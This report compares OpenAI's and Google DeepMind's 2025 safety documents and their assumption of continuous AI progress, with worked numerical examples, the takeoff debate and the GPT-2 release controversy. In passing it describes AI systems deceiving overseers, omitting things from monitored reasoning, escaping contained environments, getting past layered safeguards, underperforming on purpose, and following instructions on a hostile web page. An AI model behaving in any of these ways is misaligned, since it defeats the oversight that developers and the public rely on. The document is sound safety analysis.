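# The assumption of continuous AI progress in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety strategies, and what follows if it fails

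## Two 2025 documents and the question of smooth or sudden progress

The continuity assumption is the expectation that AI systems will grow more capable gradually, with no great leap from a system that can do little to one that can do nearly everything. This matters to AI companies because they must plan safeguards for models that do not exist yet. A company can learn from its present model how to make the next one safe if the next one is only somewhat stronger, but that experience is much less useful if the next model may be unlike anything before it.

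In the spring of 2025, two leading AI developers put in writing their assumption that AI progress will be continuous. OpenAI did so in March in a statement on its website, and Google DeepMind did so in April in a long technical paper. Both companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, and both documents concern how to do so without grave harm. This report covers what each company gains by assuming continuity and what it would have to change if the assumption proved wrong.

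### Who speaks in the two texts, and how firmly

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a statement of broad principles with no named author. The company writes as "we", describes the text as a "current snapshot" of its thinking, and concedes at the end that it could be wrong about how progress will unfold. One principle is to layer safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Another is to look for safety methods that work better as models improve.

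Google DeepMind's document is a research paper with thirty named authors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lays out a technical plan against "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. One section argues for each of the plan's five assumptions, the last of which is approximate continuity. The paper describes the plan as exploratory, as a research agenda, and as a roadmap rather than a solution.

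One of the thirty, Samuel Albanie, worked mostly on the assumptions and discussed them in a podcast interview, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025). Filan suggested that little in the paper would surprise anyone who already followed AI safety. Albanie did not really dispute this, but said the point was to set out the approach, explain its choices and expose them to criticism. He thought it highly likely that the company would revise the plan within the five years or so that the paper looks ahead.

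Each company keeps its rules in a separate document, which it writes for itself and can revise. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) announced the Google DeepMind paper on 2 April in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. They offered it as a "starting point" for conversations with the rest of the industry and referred readers to the framework for how the company tests its models and applies safeguards. The two texts are good evidence of how the companies reason, but much weaker evidence of what either company will do under pressure.

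The headline of Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, turns a possibility in the Google DeepMind paper into a forecast. Shah and colleagues write that they are highly uncertain about timing and find it "plausible" that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030.

### What the companies mean by AGI, misuse and misalignment

Dragan and colleagues define AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues need a more precise definition, so they borrow a level from an earlier classification by Morris and others. That level, "Exceptional AGI", is a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Filan found this odd, since anyone who learns the basics of juggling is better at it than 99 per cent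 of people. Albanie replied that the comparison group contains only people who have the skill. For juggling, he would count those who can keep perhaps three balls in the air.

OpenAI does not define AGI in its statement. It writes only that it now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, a press account of the statement, includes a more specific definition. According to The Information, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks and generates at least $100 billion in profit.

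The vagueness matters little for OpenAI if its premise is right. When ability rises gradually, no single release marks the arrival of AGI, and a company does better to tie its safeguards to particular dangerous abilities. Shah and colleagues come close to saying this when they offer Exceptional AGI as an illustration, because different harms depend on different capabilities and no single level marks the start of all of them.

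Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as people intend, and misalignment is its failure. OpenAI calls a system misaligned when its behaviour is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, and includes actions a system takes for its user that have unintended bad consequences. Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" in an unusually broad sense. The reason for the harmful output has to lie in the system or its training, where an investigator could in principle find it, but the system need not be able to state that reason. For example, they count it as misalignment when a model agrees with whatever view its user has just expressed, a habit it may have picked up because the people who rated its answers in training preferred agreement. If a model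 tells a joke about death to someone who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral, they class the harm as a mistake, because its cause lies outside the system. Under OpenAI's definition, the joke might well count as misalignment.

The definitions of misuse differ in a similar way. OpenAI defines it as any human use of AI that violates laws and democratic values, such as censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda and phishing. Shah and colleagues define it as a user deliberately having the system cause harm against the developer's intent. OpenAI's definition would therefore cover a developer that used its own system for bad ends, but Shah and colleagues' would not.

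OpenAI also lists a third kind of failure, societal disruption, which includes growing inequality and shifts in dominant values. Shah and colleagues describe a similar category, structural risks, which are harms that arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. They leave these risks, along with mistakes, outside the scope of their paper. Google DeepMind therefore relies on continuity for a limited purpose, preventing severe harm from misuse and misalignment, while OpenAI relies on it for nearly everything, from dealing with present-day scams to helping whole societies adjust.

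### How fast progress is, and whether it jumps

"AI progress is fast" and "AI progress comes in jumps" are separate claims, though people often treat them as the same. To illustrate the difference, suppose a company releases six models, A to F, and scores each from 0 to 100 on the same broad test of general capabilities. Compute means the amount of calculation used to train a model, here in arbitrary units.

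| Model | Compute | Month of release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 36 | 50 |
| E | 16 | 39 | 60 |
| F | 32 | 40 | 70 |

The score rises by ten points with each doubling of compute. If each doubling is plotted as one step along the axis, the scores form a straight line with no jumps. Someone who had seen only models A to D and knew how much compute would go into F could have forecast F's score exactly.

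Plotted against time, the same scores rise by ten points a year for three years and then by twenty points in four months. Someone who extended the yearly trend would have expected a score of about 53 in month 40 and 70 only in month 60, so Model F arrives twenty months ahead of the trend. This looks very much like a jump, although the models and scores are the same.

Suppose instead that models E and F never appear, and that the company releases its next model on schedule in month 48, with a score of 60, but using only 5 per cent more compute than model D. Progress over calendar time looks normal. Yet the earlier relation between compute and score would lead one to expect a gain of about 0.7 points, and the actual gain is roughly fourteen times larger. This may still not be a jump, because a year of hard work by researchers, or much better training data, might account for all of it. Shah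 and colleagues therefore count research effort and data as inputs alongside compute. Their assumption concerns capability relative to those inputs and sets no limit on how fast capability may grow in calendar time.

Filan told Albanie that he had at first misunderstood the assumption. Albanie confirmed that he meant progress is smooth relative to things like compute and research effort, not necessarily over calendar time.

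Even progress described as continuous comes in steps, because companies release models one at a time. A jump is a gain far larger than expected from the earlier trend, so whether a gain counts as a jump depends on which trend is used. The practical difference is whether there are intermediate models to test. In the table, somebody could test model E, find out what a score of 60 makes possible and use the result to prepare for 70, although they would have only a month. If the company had gone straight from 50 to 70, there would have been no model E to test.

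### The dispute over takeoff

Researchers have disagreed since long before ChatGPT about whether the "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, would be abrupt.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the abrupt view in 1959, in a passage that Shah and colleagues quote. He wrote that an "explosion" will follow once a machine is good enough to design a better one, and guessed that the first such machine would cost $100 million. He thought there would be little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it was "somewhere near to the critical size", so the transition from no very good machines to a great many would be very short.

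Good's claim about warning has not held up well, because AI systems became useful long before any of them could replace their designers. His claim about machines that design better machines is still open, and the later debate depends mostly on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, made the fuller case for abrupt gains. In 2008 he named five factors that could produce them: cascades, in which one advance opens the way to the next; cycles, in which a cascade can repeat itself; insight, a single idea that makes many problems easier; recursion, in which a system improves the machinery that does the improving; and unknown unknowns. In 2013 he recast the argument in economic terms, as a question about the returns on using thought to produce more thought. A developer puts computing power or better algorithms into an AI system, gets more intellectual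 labour from it, and uses that labour to build a better system. If the returns are high enough, each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

Shah and colleagues accept much of this, including that cycles and recursion could drastically speed up progress in calendar time. They deny that progress would jump relative to inputs, because research done by machines is itself an input and would increase greatly. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of axis, as with models E and F. The remaining question is whether some insight could yield far more capability than the effort behind it would suggest.

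Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He found the arguments for a sudden jump weak, and reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable machine, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that people are already using. Gradual progress could still be fast, and on this view AI may change the world enormously before the strongest systems appear. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question again at length in late 2021, but neither changed his mind much.

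Much else in AI safety depends on whether progress is sudden or smooth. Someone who expects a sudden jump will tend to sort AI systems into weak ones, which are harmless but from which we can learn little about the dangerous kind, and strong ones, with which we might not recover from the first serious error. That person will take little comfort from a safety method that works on today's models, since nothing shows that it will still work after the jump. Someone who expects smooth progress also expects intermediate systems, such as a model that tries to deceive its overseers but does it badly. Researchers can catch that model, study it and try again. They might even use a trustworthy system of about human ability to help make its successor trustworthy. People with these different expectations can draw opposite lessons from the same event, and OpenAI remarks that people in the field saw the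 release of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on the kind of progress they expected.

Both companies expect smooth progress, but OpenAI says it is open to being wrong about this, and Albanie told Filan that one benefit of writing the assumptions down was having to ask when the Google DeepMind team would need to "throw some of this stuff away". This reference uses its own term, "trigger condition", for the point at which a company's continuity assumption fails and its strategy would have to change. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Google DeepMind's section on continuity contains a formal trigger. Anyone writing one would first have to choose whether to measure progress against time or compute, because month 40 of the invented series would seem to break the assumption when measured against time but look ordinary when measured against compute.

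## What Google DeepMind assumes about jumps in capability

Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large, discontinuous jumps. They measure progress against these inputs, not calendar time.

The word "general" in the definition allows for surprises on single tasks, and "approximate" allows for some irregularity in the overall trend. The assumption also applies only when inputs rise gradually, as they do when a company trains each model with somewhat more compute and better methods than the last. A developer that multiplied its compute a thousandfold in one step might well get a startling jump in capability without contradicting the assumption. Companies therefore have partial control over how much each model differs from the last.

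Capability can rise without a break and still accelerate so steeply that two neighbouring models have little in common. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues also count sufficiently drastic acceleration of this kind as a jump, provided that it is relative to inputs and not merely to time.

Google DeepMind's example of a jump too big to handle is a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. In that case, it writes, it would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Most conceivable surprises are much smaller, so it also needs a way to tell which of those its approach can handle.

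### Which surprises are tolerable

Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

Google DeepMind considers an improvement too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. It sets this condition because the harms it worries about most depend on carrying out complex plans, which takes reliable performance. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step half the time will complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed about a third of the time, and at 99 per cent about nine times in ten. A model that suddenly manages each step half the time is therefore still very unlikely to complete the plan, and its developer has a chance to respond before a later model becomes reliable.

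The condition on frequency is there because each surprise calls for special effort, which a company can reasonably make for a few surprises but not for a steady stream. The condition on generality is there because real-life tasks usually need many abilities at once. If a model leaps ahead on only one of them, the others probably limit the harm it can do.

To see how the conditions work together, imagine a company that tests every model on the same ten tasks, one of which is finding exploitable flaws in software. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Each new model has used 50 per cent more compute than the one before and has gained about three points on every task. The next model could turn out in several ways:

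| | Software flaws | Average of the other nine tasks | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5 | 40 | 36.5 |
| Next model, as the trend predicts | 8 | 43 | 39.5 |
| Next model, partial gain on one task | 45 | 43 | 43.2 |
| Next model, leap to reliability on one task | 95 | 43 | 48.2 |
| Next model, leap across all tasks | 95 | 90 | 90.5 |

A partial gain like this is tolerable if such jumps are rare. The score of 45 is far above the 8 that the trend predicted, but the model still fails more than half the time, and its other abilities remain on trend. Shah and colleagues concede that a moderately large jump can carry some risk. For example, someone hunting for software flaws can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and may lose nothing by failing. If the attempts are independent, five tries at 45 per cent give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The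 argument from reliability is therefore strongest for plans that allow only one try. Shah and colleagues also note, in discussing measurement, that modern language models often produce at least one correct answer even on complex tasks when given many attempts.

The leap to reliability on one task is harder to classify. The model has gone from almost always failing to succeeding 95 per cent of the time, which breaks the condition on size, but the leap affects only that task. The paper lists the conditions together, so on a literal reading this surprise is intolerable. But the assumption concerns general capabilities, and the average across all ten tasks is only about nine points above forecast. The assumption could therefore hold even when one of the conditions fails, and Shah and colleagues do not discuss how to treat such a case. How much the leap matters would depend largely on whether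 the other abilities really are bottlenecks. They probably are for an AI system acting alone, but a skilled criminal who lacked only this one ability could supply the rest, so the narrow leap might be enough.

The leap across all tasks is so large and so general that a single one would violate the assumption. The company reached an average of 90.5 with 50 per cent more compute. If the old trend had continued in a straight line, it would have needed eighteen more generations and roughly 1,500 times the compute.

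Real cases would be harder to judge, because Shah and colleagues attach no numbers to the three conditions. They come closest in their review of the evidence, where they treat a jump from chance to above 90 per cent as the size needed for the most concerning risks to surprise them. They give no comparable figure for how often surprises can occur before they are too frequent, or for how many tasks a surprise must affect to count as general.

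### What follows from assuming continuity

The most direct benefit is being able to test safety methods on intermediate models. For example, a company might monitor its models by reading their written reasoning, believing that it fairly reflects what they will do. If the next model starts to leave important things out of its reasoning, testers can discover this while the model is still too weak to do great damage.

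Shah and colleagues stress that the continuity assumption does not remove the need for foresight, but they think it also justifies forecasting by extending trends. A company that sees its models getting better at cyberattacks can improve its detection of misuse at the same pace. It can also strengthen the closed environments in which it runs its models before any model can copy itself out of them. To do this, the company has to know what its current models can do, or it will extend the wrong trend. Releasing models helps, since users are likely to find abilities that the company has missed.

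A third consequence is that the safety methods need not work for arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues plan for abilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", meaning the next few large increases in training. They acknowledge that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time. So they mostly prefer methods that a company can quickly add to its existing training process, even if these are imperfect.

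The last consequence is that they can defer work on some risks. With most technologies, they argue, developers should release in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. That approach doesn't work for severe harm, which has to be prevented before the first case. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. Yet precautions against a distant danger rest on little evidence, and may turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term they take from the first *International AI Safety Report*. They respond by working now on risks that foreseeable capabilities could bring about, and deferring those that would need capabilities not yet foreseeable. If progress is continuous, a deferred risk should become foreseeable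 before it becomes real. They add the condition that safety research has to accelerate along with everything else.

One of the risks Shah and colleagues deferred is goal drift, in which a system learns so much while it is running, after training has ended, that it revises its basic concepts and its goals shift with them. Safety training might then no longer hold. They thought current models learned far too weakly in this way for it to happen soon. They cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 had expected AI systems to lag well behind humans at learning how to learn, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test this skill by being easy for people and hard for AI. They also advised watching this ability closely to notice when goal drift became more plausible.

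Scores on that benchmark have since risen a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. One of the paper's reasons for putting off the risk is therefore weaker than it was in April 2025, although a high score does not show that any model's goals drift, and the Foundation has since built harder versions.

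Google DeepMind also defers addressing the new risks of superintelligence, which it describes, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. It reasons that such a system would probably have abilities nobody has yet thought of, and that mitigations for unknown abilities are hard to design. It also expects that automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete before superintelligence arrives. Safety would then depend on what it calls bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already aligned help align their successors better than humans could.

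This argument depends heavily on continuity. Bootstrapping requires a series of intermediate systems, each good enough to help align the next and close enough to it for the help to be useful. If capabilities jumped from today's models straight to superintelligence, no human or AI system would be able to do that work. Shah and colleagues note that the intermediate systems must also actually be aligned. Monitoring and access controls may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they do not make it try its best to align the next one.

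Shah and colleagues defer some superhuman abilities, but their approach covers systems with moderately superhuman skills or concepts, which they hope to supervise with the help of other AI systems. They also include AI systems that do the same sort of AI research as people do, but defer the possibility of a system editing its own weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model behaves.

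### What happens if the assumption fails

Shah and colleagues offer four lines of evidence for continuity, drawn from the history of technology, broad benchmarks, single tasks and the weakness of arguments for future jumps. They judge the case "relatively robust" but do not claim certainty. If improvements become harder to predict, they expect that safety buffers will have to widen. A safety buffer is the distance between the capability level at which a company acts and the level at which serious harm becomes possible.

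Suppose that serious harm becomes possible at a score of 60 on some test, and that a company needs one model generation to build new protections. If no generation ever gains more than 5 points, the company can wait until a model scores 55 before starting. If a generation might gain 25 points, it has to start at 35, and it will build and pay for protections that many of its models turn out not to need. If a generation might gain any amount, no score is low enough to be safe, and the company has to protect even its weakest model as if the next one could be the strongest imaginable. Shah and colleagues are referring to this last case when they write that adequate protection becomes economically infeasible if progress is completely unpredictable.

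A company might instead keep its buffers narrow and respond to each surprise with a crash effort. Google DeepMind thinks this could work for some surprises, but calls it expensive and unsustainable as a general strategy.

Some surprises could also come from outside the company. Developers control when they use their own new elicitation methods, which are ways of getting a model to show its full ability. But if outsiders discover a method that works through ordinary access and makes a released model much more capable, users everywhere gain abilities that have not passed any safety test. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing". Wider buffers for the next model or a slower release schedule would not undo it, because the model is already in use.

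Shah and colleagues consider a shift away from the current AI paradigm unlikely in the near future, partly because the current approach has a large head start in money and expertise. They define this paradigm as systems that rely on learning and search, and that improve through more computation, more data and better algorithms. Systems that barely learn from data would fall outside it, as would uploaded human minds. If such a shift came, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They worry much less about progress under the current paradigm slowing drastically. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but the danger it addresses would also shrink.

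A radically new training method could also arrive within the current paradigm and do much better than existing methods from the start. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but does not rule it out. Such a method would not count as a paradigm shift, so the call for a fundamental rethink would not clearly apply, even if the resulting model were as surprising as one from a new paradigm.

In their section on continuity, Shah and colleagues set no formal trigger for concluding that the assumption has failed and name nobody responsible for deciding that it has. They also don't say what the company would do immediately afterwards, such as whether it would stop training, withhold the model or warn other developers. Their remark about economic infeasibility raises the question of whether a company should keep building stronger systems once it can no longer afford to protect against them, but they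 don't answer it.

### Mowshowitz's objection and a reply

Soon after the paper appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, called its continuity assumption "scary as all hell" in *On Google's Safety Plan* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He praised the company for publishing its approach at all and accepted the paper's other core assumptions, though he was less confident in the current paradigm than Google DeepMind is.

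He was not persuaded that it was safe to rely on the assumption of continuous progress. He took into account that jumps are rare in other fields, but thought that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been relatively discontinuous, at least as seen from outside. He expected more such jumps, with much larger effects on society, especially once AI systems were helping to improve AI.

He also asked what jumps would count as too large, too frequent or too general, and how heavily the company was relying on the answer. He described this as "talking price". Both sides agree that some jumps would break the approach, but they disagree about how big a jump would have to be to do so and how likely one is.

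Mowshowitz did not object to planning mostly for continuous progress, but he argued that a company should also prepare in advance for a huge jump in capability from one of its own experiments, with a plan that could be much less detailed than the main one. He saw the existing plan as pressing a big red alarm button, and he thought even that required decisions about who may press it, when they must, and what happens afterwards. Because time would be short and the pressure not to press it would be great, he wanted strong commitments in advance, including inside companies like Google.

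He also worried that a model's behaviour could change abruptly even if its capabilities improved smoothly, because a strategy can become worth trying once the model is good enough to carry it out. Risk could then build up gradually and cause harm all at once. Shah and colleagues discuss a related idea, threshold effects, in which reaching some level of ability unlocks others together, and they consider it the most compelling argument for future jumps. They expect the impact to be small, since other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress in jumps. Their reasoning addresses the claim that capability will jump, but not the claim that a smooth rise in capability could suddenly change a model's behaviour.

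Mowshowitz argued that a risk can be expected and still arrive remarkably fast, so being able to foresee it is no reason to postpone work on it. He suspected that the paper was already wrong to treat goal drift as far off.

A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors replied below the post that the GPT models Mowshowitz had named were "firmly within our definition of continuity", and that the authors intended their approach to handle larger jumps than those. The commenter suggested that a release could look like a big jump to users while its developer had seen continuous progress, and added that the authors could be wrong about jumps.

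The reply makes the assumption somewhat clearer, because it shows that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would not count as a trigger. But it gives no upper limit and does not address the request for an emergency plan. The difference between what users and developers see also matters more than the commenter allowed. A developer that has watched a model improve gradually can prepare its own safeguards, but the people who must patch software or update laws see only the release, so they face a sudden jump.

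Other commenters disagreed about how far Google DeepMind can rely on the assumption. One called it "rather convenient" for a company that wants to keep moving fast, and suspected that Google DeepMind would ignore or amend a published safety plan that got in the way. Another thought some form of the assumption was reasonably likely to hold, but not likely enough to be a premise in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An assumption with a 90 per cent chance of being true may be a good basis for deciding what to research first, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a system will not cause severe harm, since that conclusion would lose its support one time in ten. Shah and colleagues use continuity mainly to guide research, but if the assumption failed, no dedicated mitigations would be ready for the risks they defer.

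## OpenAI's contrast between a discontinuous and a continuous world

OpenAI's case for continuity is much shorter than Google DeepMind's. It takes up a few paragraphs near the start of the March 2025 statement, contains no data, and compares two imagined worlds. In the discontinuous world, AI systems go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. In the continuous world, they gradually become useful, and the first AGI is one system in a long series. OpenAI writes that it used to expect the discontinuous world but no longer does, and it uses this change of mind to justify releasing models in steps.

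### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems have grown steadily more useful over the years, and the first AGI will be one more point in that series.
2. If AGI came in a single moment, a developer could only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".
3. If AGI comes as part of a series, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.
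4. Laboratory experiments cannot teach a developer everything it needs to know, so it must also test its systems in the real world.
5. Releasing today's systems therefore helps to make later ones safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI does not explain why practice is the only option in the discontinuous world. Presumably it thinks, as people who expect a jump tend to, that developers can learn little about the dangerous systems after the jump from the weak ones before it. A developer can still practice its own conduct, such as guarding a model against theft or holding back a product it would like to sell. To do so, it has to treat a weak model as if it were dangerous.

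The point about laboratories comes from a later part of the statement, but the argument for release depends on it. A company can learn from a system by testing it privately, so unless public use reveals things that testers miss, continuity is a reason to study each system closely but not to release it.

The argument also assumes, though OpenAI does not say so, that lessons carry over from one system to the next. Suppose a company finds that people get its chatbot to write phishing emails by claiming to train office staff in security. It teaches the next chatbot to resist the trick, and the lesson carries over because the same sort of user will try the same thing. But if the next product can also browse the web and send emails by itself, it might obey instructions on a hostile web page, and nobody could have learned about that from the chatbot. Continuity makes such gaps less likely, since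 successive systems tend to resemble each other, but two systems with similar test scores can still face different dangers.

OpenAI partly acknowledges this. It warns against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that present training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort, and it calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training paradigms. In the same statement, OpenAI says it is now working through a "new paradigm" of chain-of-thought models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. So by its own account, the kind of change that makes old lessons less reliable was already under way. Its answer is to learn from real-world use of the new models as well, but those lessons come only after the first release, which has to rely on older lessons and pre-release tests.

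Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar doubt in a second *Fortune* article, Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He thought iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, and pointed out that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from its earlier releases.

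In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz praised most of the statement and agreed that releasing models in steps was helpful for now, given proper precautions. He also accepted that no single instant separates AGI from everything before it. But he thought that a series of systems could still contain "phase changes", after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He listed as plausible past cases the three GPT models that he also named in his criticism of Google DeepMind, the reasoning model o1, and Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks. He expected the most important cases to lie ahead, and thought it quite likely that safety methods would fail just as failure became more dangerous, because growing capability would cause both.

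His list of past cases is weak evidence, since he went by how each release felt and compared none of them with a trend. But the worry about precautions does not depend on the list. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's layered safeguards would resolve it, because he did not expect the layers to fail independently of one another. He thought the skills that get a very capable model past one layer would mostly get it past the rest, so he would count four extra layers as perhaps one extra chance to stop it.

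### What happened with GPT-2

As an example of the caution it associates with the discontinuous world, OpenAI cites its 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2. Outsiders and former staff have disputed what that episode shows.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write a coherent page or more, though it often needed several tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonations, abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the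 decision an experiment, was not sure that it was right, and knew that other researchers could reproduce the work.

In May it released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. It called this method staged release and said its purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage.

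A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had by then tested readers on GPT-2 articles, with a person picking out the better samples, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72 per cent of readers found these articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings or actual misuse could still change its plan to release the full model.

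OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. One reason was that readers had rated its text only slightly more credible than the August version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown, however, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had still seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

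Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. It argued that suppressing access suits only some dangerous technologies, and that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for progress. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

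### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, objected to the new account within days of its publication. Nolan reported that he wrote on X that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of it rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

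He also asked for evidence that the caution had been "disproportionate" given what people knew in 2019. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he granted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but said this did not make it a responsible choice at the time.

Mowshowitz quoted a version of the passage in which OpenAI described a level of caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of today's systems and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the later text, "outsized caution" replaces the "disproportionate" wording, and OpenAI writes that it "initially didn't release" the model. The company appears to have softened the passage, and "initially" allows for the releases that followed.

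The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI gives the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding the model and never mentions AGI. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), on which Brundage was second author, OpenAI describes staged release as a way to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Outsiders understood it the same way long before the dispute. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse and for society to adapt. This is very close to OpenAI's current explanation of iterative deployment. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) also uses GPT-2 as an example of gradual release.

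OpenAI's account has some support, though, because the company did treat GPT-2 partly as practice in 2019. It wrote in its February announcement that the field would eventually have to decide when to publish such work. It also completed every stage of the release, even after others had released larger models, to give developers of future powerful models a test case. Yet it expected safety concerns to "grow over time", so it was practising for a gradual rise in danger at least as much as for a single moment. These are the reasons OpenAI gave publicly, and some of its staff may have had others.

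GPT-2's release also differed from OpenAI's current iterative deployment in that all four sizes of the model existed by May 2019. Lessons from the smaller versions could help the company decide when to release the largest, but could not help it build a safer one.

OpenAI's argument links caution to a discontinuous world and release to a continuous one. But a company that fears phishing has the same reason to be careful whether its next model will be slightly or vastly better. If Brundage is right that the GPT-2 release was both cautious and iterative, giving up the belief in a single AGI moment is not in itself a reason to be less cautious.

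Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist and asking for "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could act on them, which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI doesn't ask for such evidence in its document. It writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it wants to develop mitigations early, even for systems far from release. The complaint is stronger against the reasoning in the two-worlds passage. If the best lessons come from releasing a model, release becomes the default, and anyone who wants a delay has to explain why this model is an exception.

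Mowshowitz also argued that when capability grows exponentially, a company that waits until it can see the harm will respond too late. He feared that people would remember only that OpenAI had looked silly in 2019. Jack Clark, another author of the GPT-2 announcement, later drew a lesson closer to OpenAI's. In remarks that software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Clark called it a big problem to justify present policy by imagined future risks. He still stood by the announcement's advice that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

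### ChatGPT and the other effects of a release

OpenAI's other example is the divided reaction to ChatGPT, which it attributes to people's different expectations about progress. Mowshowitz thought this missed the main effects of the release, which set off a huge increase in AI use and spending, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. People can disagree about whether those effects were good, but they would have been the same in either world.

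He also mentioned that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by studying its outputs, and that a company that releases each model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same. OpenAI bases its conclusion that deployment aids safety on the lessons of release, without weighing these downsides against them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described ChatGPT as less of a leap than it seemed. Asked in an interview why it had surprised people so much, he said he did not know and noted that the company already had the model, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The surprise therefore seems to have come largely from releasing an existing ability in a form that anyone could use.

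The Decoder observed that the new view suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Mowshowitz thought the company released models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety case agreed with the business case more or less by coincidence. Neither remark shows that progress is discontinuous, but both make it more important for OpenAI to have a way of finding out if it is wrong.

### What OpenAI would do about unacceptable risks

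OpenAI expects that it may one day face models whose risks are unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It writes that it will work hard to reduce those risks so that people can still have the benefits, and names four things that it may do in the meantime:

- test the model in secure, controlled settings;
- deploy it only into constrained environments;
- limit it to trusted users;
- release tools, systems or technologies that the AI has developed, and not the AI itself.

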